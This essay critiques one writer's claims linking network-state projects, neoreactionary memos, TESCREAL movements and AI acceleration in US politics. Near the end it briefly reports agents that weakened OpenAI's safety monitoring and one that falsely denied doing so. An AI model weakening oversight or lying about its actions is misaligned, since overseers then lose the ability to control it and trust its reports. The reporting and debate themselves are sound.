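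Officials and businessmen in Uruguay describe something much more modest. Bastitta appeared before Colonia's departmental council on 4 November to explain the deal. He denied that Praxis was "technofascist" or would have its own legal regime (Abella, *Propietario de +Colonia defendió acuerdo con Praxis*, 2026). President Yamandú Orsi, who had earlier praised +Colonia as "very innovative", has met Brown. But Orsi's chief of staff, Alejandro Sánchez, told local councillors that Praxis would have to obey Uruguayan law without exceptions (la diaria, *Alejandro Sánchez se reunió con ediles del FA de Colonia*, 2026).

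Brown has good reasons to exaggerate the project and Bastitta has equally good reasons to play it down, but the arrangements known so far support Bastitta. Members will rent homes from a developer in a country where they have no special rights, which is roughly the club Kling described. Caras y Caretas' *Segregación, colonialismo y falsa ciudad inteligente* reports that a group of residents from Colonia and elsewhere rejects both projects as segregation and colonialism. They can complain to elected councillors, who have already questioned Bastitta.

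### Greenland

Troy extended his argument to American foreign policy in "Meet the Bros Behind Trump's Greenland Bluster", an article that traced Trump's talk of acquiring Greenland to the network state movement. Two facts make the connection seem plausible. Brown had visited the island, and wrote on X in November 2024 that he had gone to try to buy it. The next month, Trump chose Ken Howery, a co-founder of PayPal and of Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, as ambassador to Denmark. In the post announcing his choice, Trump called American ownership of Greenland "an absolute necessity", according to RealClearBooks' *The Case for Greenland* (2024).

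Neither fact shows that Praxis influenced Trump. He suggested buying Greenland in 2019, two years before Praxis began to raise money. Howery had served as Trump's ambassador to Sweden, which explains the appointment more simply than a plan to found a city does. Howery's connection to Praxis runs mainly through Thiel, who declined to invest in it directly.

There is better evidence that people in the movement hoped to benefit from the policy. Reuters reported in April 2025 that some technology investors were promoting Greenland as a site for a lightly regulated "freedom city", and that Howery took the idea seriously. If Howery acted on it, Troy would have a case that the movement had influenced US policy on Greenland, but he would still need other evidence that the movement was why Trump wanted the island.

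A forced acquisition would also contradict Srinivasan's principle of consent. Greenland has about 57,000 people and an elected parliament. In a poll published in January 2025, 85% of Greenlanders said they did not want to join the United States.

### Leaving a state and taking one over

Greenland raises a problem for Troy's whole list, because he often treats exit and capture as one project. Capture means gaining control of the government itself, which a group that wants only to leave a country has no need to do. The Point's *Turbo America* shows why the two are easy to conflate. Its writer went to Austin for a "pop-up city" where entrepreneurs were discussing new American cities and network states, and came across a protest while Elon Musk was dismantling parts of the federal government. Some of the same people may well have approved of both the plans for new cities and Musk's work in government.

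San Francisco is Troy's main example of capture. In a 2023 podcast interview that Duran covered for The New Republic, Srinivasan proposed a "tech Zionism" there, in which loyal citizens known as "grays" would wear symbols and greet one another on the street. He imagined the grays winning over the police with banquets and jobs for officers' relatives, and then keeping "blues", his word for progressives, out of gray-controlled districts. Troy mistakenly attributes the proposal to Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, although his article links to Duran's under a summary that names Srinivasan.

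The mistake matters because Tan has mostly worked through elections. He gave money to the successful 2022 campaign to recall the city's district attorney. Rich donors may have too much influence over such campaigns, but all the city's voters could take part in the recall. Troy also mentions that Altman advised Daniel Lurie after Lurie's election as mayor, which is evidence of access rather than control. Srinivasan's plan is much worse because it would turn parts of an existing city into something like Troy's country club, with the police on the members' side.

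The Freedom Cities combine exit and capture. In 2023 Trump proposed a contest to design up to ten new cities on empty federal land. Supporters say such places could build cheap homes quickly and approve new reactors and medical treatments faster. Wired reported in March 2025 that groups promoting the idea, including people from Próspera, were drafting legislation to exempt the cities from some federal rules. The residents would all choose to live there, as Srinivasan wants, but the land belongs to the American public, and a reactor accident or an unsafe drug could harm people far outside the city.

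Anyone who wants to leave a state's laws without leaving its land needs that state's permission. This gives promoters of exit a strong reason to seek political power, and it is the best argument for Troy's treatment of exit and the pursuit of power together. But the projects' methods differ a great deal. Praxis negotiated with a developer and has to obey Uruguayan law, while the Honduran Congress removed four judges before it created the ZEDEs.

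## How Troy connects exit politics to AI and acceleration

Troy wrote about Silicon Valley's beliefs on artificial intelligence before he made his full case against the network state, and at first he kept the two subjects apart. His *Wide Angle* column *Understanding TESCREAL* does not mention network states, charter cities or leaving a country. It must date from April or May 2023, because it refers to a proposal that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published at the end of March and to the debt ceiling crisis, which Congress ended in early June.

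### Seven movements and a Russian connection

The philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements while working with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Transhumanists want to improve the human body and mind with technology. Extropians hope to extend life without limit, and singularitarians expect AI to design its own successors and greatly speed up progress. Cosmists want to spread intelligence through space. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

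Troy argues that these movements share an authoritarian "ends justify the means" mindset. He worries that a believer might accept terrible harm today for a tiny gain in humanity's safety. For example, if a trillion people will live in the future provided humanity survives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average. Troy's cautionary example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he wanted to get rich so that he could give the money away.

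Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that philosophers in these movements mostly treat such sums as paradoxes and try to resolve them. The large effective altruist funders also support charities for people alive today. Most people who worry about AI expect it to become dangerous within decades, so they don't need a trillion future lives to justify their concern. Brennan's argument is stronger than Troy's. The people Troy accuses of making "urgent demands" were asking governments to act, as all kinds of campaigners do.

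Troy relies most heavily on cosmism. He takes it to mean the Russian school of Nikolai Fyodorov, who hoped to resurrect the dead, and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, and he cites the scholar Marlène Laruelle on its importance to Russian nationalism. But Torres, in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, explains that the C in TESCREAL stands for a modern version founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel borrowed the name from the Russians, and the two movements share an interest in space and immortality, but not in Russian power. Troy also says that Tsiolkovsky deeply influenced Elon Musk, but rocket engineers can use Tsiolkovsky's equation without adopting his philosophy.

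From this Troy concludes that the TESCREAL movements are "integral to the Eurasianist worldview", a Russian doctrine that sets Russia against the liberal West. He names no contact between any of their members and the Kremlin, and his only evidence, as with *Project Russia*, is a resemblance between ideas. He admits that grouping so many beliefs together might look "dangerously reductive".

### The neoreactionary memos

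On 5 February 2025, while Musk's DOGE team was gaining access to federal computer systems, Troy released two anonymous memos that other people had written about the neoreactionaries, whose main writers are Yarvin and the British philosopher Nick Land.

*Capture of U.S. Critical Infrastructure by Neoreactionaries* (2025) accuses Musk of hijacking the Trump administration for his own purposes. It places him in a network with Yarvin, Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and Balaji Srinivasan, which it says wants to replace democracy with a "CEO Monarch". *The Imminent Neoreactionary Threat to the American Republic* (2025) adds J.D. Vance to the list and compares DOGE's actions with a plan Yarvin published in 2022, in which a new president would purge the civil service, ignore the courts and take control of the police.

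Much of the detail is publicly documented. A senior Treasury official lost his post after refusing to give DOGE access to the payments system. Vance mentioned Yarvin just before advising Trump to fire "every single mid-level bureaucrat". Srinivasan suggested in an email, which The New York Times quoted in 2021, that the neoreactionaries' online following could expose a "hostile reporter".

The writers were less careful than their footnotes suggest. They credit the Times article to Kevin Roose, but Cade Metz wrote it. *Capture* says Thiel concluded that democracy was incompatible with technological progress, but he actually wrote that he no longer believed "freedom and democracy are compatible". The other memo quotes him correctly but wrongly places Praxis in Greenland, which Praxis's founder had only visited. Three of the links in *Capture* end in a tag that ChatGPT adds, so the writers apparently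 used it to find some of their sources.

The common plan is an inference. *Capture* quotes a young DOGE recruit's online profile, "There are cathedrals everywhere for those with the eyes to see it", and takes it as a reference to "the Cathedral", Yarvin's name for universities and the press, but the line is also a popular internet saying. *Capture* also interprets mass resignations as Yarvin's programme, although it concedes that American conservatives had long wanted to shrink the bureaucracy. Vance's remark is much better evidence, because he named his source.

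In *The Four Memos Quietly Rocking Washington* (America 2.0, 2025), Troy wrote that the memos outline an intention to install "a monarchy led by Musk, as CEO-King". That claim goes further than the evidence. In the passages the second memo quotes, Yarvin wants Trump to choose an "experienced executive" but does not name Musk. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and was trading insults with Trump within a week.

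Nobody has established who wrote the memos. Byline Times' *Silicon Valley Whistleblowers Warn Elon Musk ‘Hijacking’ Republicans to Control Entire US* (2025) reported that the people behind *Capture* called themselves former followers of neoreaction. Those behind the second memo describe themselves as a "bipartisan" network of experts. Troy described both groups as former neoreactionaries. Gil Duran recommended *Capture* in The Nerd Reich's *Memo* and wrote that "every word is real", but he also admitted that he had "no idea who wrote the memo" and was therefore very hesitant to share it. His hesitation was sensible, because readers can check the quotations and press reports but not a claim to inside knowledge.

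Both memos tie AI directly to the network state through Srinivasan's Network School, a three-month course. They say it assessed applicants partly on whether they believed Bitcoin could replace the dollar and whether they preferred AI to human courts. An AI judge would suit a country as scattered as a network state because it could hear a case anywhere at almost no cost, but the founder would presumably choose the judge. Someone in Ana's position at Harbour would want to know who had trained it and whether she could appeal to a person.

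### "Mastermind syndrome"

Troy (2025) gave a more cautious account on 3 March in *How to Understand America's Failure*. He offered thirteen "lenses" on the country's troubles and warned against "mastermind syndrome", the belief that one powerful group secretly controls events. TESCREAL is the sixth lens, Yarvin's neoreaction the ninth and the network state the tenth. He links them only loosely, calling Srinivasan a Yarvin ally and suggesting that readers consider the memos alongside the TESCREAL beliefs.

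Troy does not give AI a lens of its own. Even under TESCREAL, he writes about space travel, opposition to democracy and Musk's wish to settle other planets, and he thinks the movement has passed its peak since Bankman-Fried went to prison. The 2023 column, by contrast, was largely about AI.

Treating these as separate influences is much more believable than a single plan, but Troy does not do so consistently. He first views events through the "capture of the presidency by Russia", which he calls the most direct cause of America's change of policy towards Ukraine and Europe. He ends by saying that Trump, Putin, Musk and others want a new financial order with "a supranational monarchy to match". The Washington Spectator published his article on the memos, which discusses a CEO-King, one day after his warning about masterminds.

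Events have supported the warning. Andreessen and other technology investors backed Trump in 2024 partly because they wanted AI to advance faster. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argues that the investors badly damaged their own cause. "Decel" is their insult for anyone who slows technology down.

### Andreessen and the old rules

In April 2025, Troy told Reed Galen that AI and exit share an expectation that "everything is gonna change really soon". Technologists await the singularity, and religious believers await the second coming. Both groups, he said, can decide that "the old rules, the old systems, the old controls no longer apply", and that anyone who objects doesn't understand. Troy found the same attitude in John Perry Barlow's 1996 *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which told governments that they had no authority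 online. He considered this an interesting experiment when the internet was small, but a dangerous one now that so much of life depends on it.

This is a good description of an attitude, and Thiel later gave an almost literal example. According to The Washington Post, he said in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025 that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop science, and he suggested Yudkowsky or the climate activist Greta Thunberg. But many people expect AI to change everything and want more rules for that reason. Troy told Galen that it was all "converging into this unified philosophy". That is a much stronger claim than describing an attitude, and it is hard to reconcile with his warning the month before.

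Troy's main source on acceleration is Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Troy summarises as "either you're with us, or you're against us". Andreessen endorses accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately propelling technology forward, and borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. He lists Land among his "patron saints", along with Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Futurist poet who helped write the Italian Fascists' first programme. He also claims that slowing AI causes deaths, and that allowing them is "a form of murder".

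Andreessen says his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He includes authoritarianism among those ideas and writes that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". Troy omits these statements, which count against grouping Andreessen with Yarvin. But they are hard to reconcile with Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder. If an elected legislature required safety tests that delayed a new AI system by a year, his argument would make the legislators killers, and people seldom feel bound to respect a vote they regard as murder.

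The manifesto also overlaps with the politics of exit in ways Troy does not mention. Its list of patron saints includes Milton Friedman, his son David (Patri Friedman's father), and Paul Romer, the economist behind charter cities. But Andreessen does not propose new countries. He writes that the physical frontier is closed, "at least here on Earth", and that the open frontier is technological. He would rather governments did not pass a drug law that Srinivasan would escape by moving elsewhere.

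Supporters of exit and of acceleration are impatient with rules, and the two movements share a good deal of funding and many of the same people. Srinivasan was a partner at Andreessen's firm. Thiel funded seasteading and Yarvin's company, and Torres notes that he also co-founded the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil and gave the AI company DeepMind early funding. Srinivasan argued in a 2020 essay that the ultimate purpose of technology is to eliminate death, which is as transhumanist a belief as any in Troy's column.

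None of this amounts to one doctrine. Troy told Galen that the PayPal circle had imposed its worldview on other people, and he named Musk, Thiel, Sacks and Reid Hoffman. But Hoffman is a major Democratic donor, and *Capture* quotes him comparing Musk's attitude to Louis XIV's.

Troy told Galen that he was "pretty pro tech", and he used Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, to turn the memos into audio summaries.

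### Stopping AI and speeding it up

People who want AI development to stop are the hardest to fit into Troy's account. In the TESCREAL column, he writes that there is "no empirical evidence" for the fear that AI might wipe out humanity. He concludes that the biggest risk from AI "right now" is that alarmists will use such fears to push through sweeping policy reforms. His two examples of alarmists are Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT.

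Troy writes that Yudkowsky believes "we should bomb data centers". In the original article, published in Time, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest AI systems, set by international agreement. To enforce it, he wrote, governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan adds that governments have weighed similar risks since 1945. That is a fair defence of enforcing a treaty against countries that signed it, but Yudkowsky would also have used force against countries that had not signed.

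Troy's summary of Tegmark is less accurate. He says Tegmark called for "halting AI development". In its open letter, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months, and only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk also signed the letter.

Andreessen would have agreed with much of Troy's column. Andreessen puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a campaign of "mass demoralization". In 2023, both men thought that fear of AI was more dangerous than the thing people feared. Yet Troy would want democratic governments to control the technology, while Andreessen would mostly want them not to interfere. Their disagreement shows that we can infer little about a person's politics from their view of extinction risk.

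Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label encourages this confusion. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some assumptions, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that would surprise a medieval peasant, such as the idea that people should vote for their leaders. Brennan argues that the label is useful for pointing out shared assumptions but misleading when critics use it as though everyone who held one of the seven beliefs held all of them.

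Torres answers that the label never meant that everyone agreed. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who wants to create a new species of "posthumans", either improved people or conscious machines. Yudkowsky qualifies because he would like to build a superintelligence once someone knows how to give it human values. So does Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist, who wants to build one as soon as possible. Torres sees "only one significant difference" between them and attributes their quarrel to the "narcissism of small differences".

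This is a reasonable way to trace where ideas came from, and the personal connections Torres describes are real, but it is much less useful as a guide to politics. The one difference is whether to build the machine before anyone knows how to control it, and if Yudkowsky is right, everyone's life depends on the answer. Torres also claims that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A commenter on the article guessed that the figure was under 20% even among technology workers. Neither offered a survey to support their estimate.

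The definition does not support Troy's argument much either. He uses the demand to halt AI as an example of TESCREAL thinking, but Torres's test is whether a person wants posthumans, and someone may want AI stopped simply because they want their grandchildren to be human. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Later events have undercut Troy's claim about evidence. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. In two that ABC News described, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. These cases are far from human extinction, but they show some AI systems getting around the people supervising them, and the fear of extinction starts from that possibility.

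The politics have also changed. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, Hedges (2026) noted in October that Silicon Valley's dominant figures were "beginning to call publicly for a slowdown". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for one in September, and Musk, Sam Altman and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the call. Axios reported that Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, dismissed the legislation Amodei outlined in November as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This complaint is close to one Troy made in 2023. It also puts Sacks at odds with Musk over the pace of AI, although both memos place them in the same movement.

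Some critics still group the two camps together. Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, argues that "doomers" are AI insiders who warn that their own technology could destroy humanity and conclude that they should have unfettered control of it. That is a fair suspicion to have of a chief executive, but it does not fit Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to have the technology, and it poorly fits Amodei's proposal, which would let the government block risky training.

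In the introduction to *The America 2.0 Reading List* (2026), which he last updated in September, Troy still includes "Silicon Valley's dreams of exit" among the themes a reader should understand, alongside Russia's political strategists and the money behind the anti-democratic right. He does not mention AI there.
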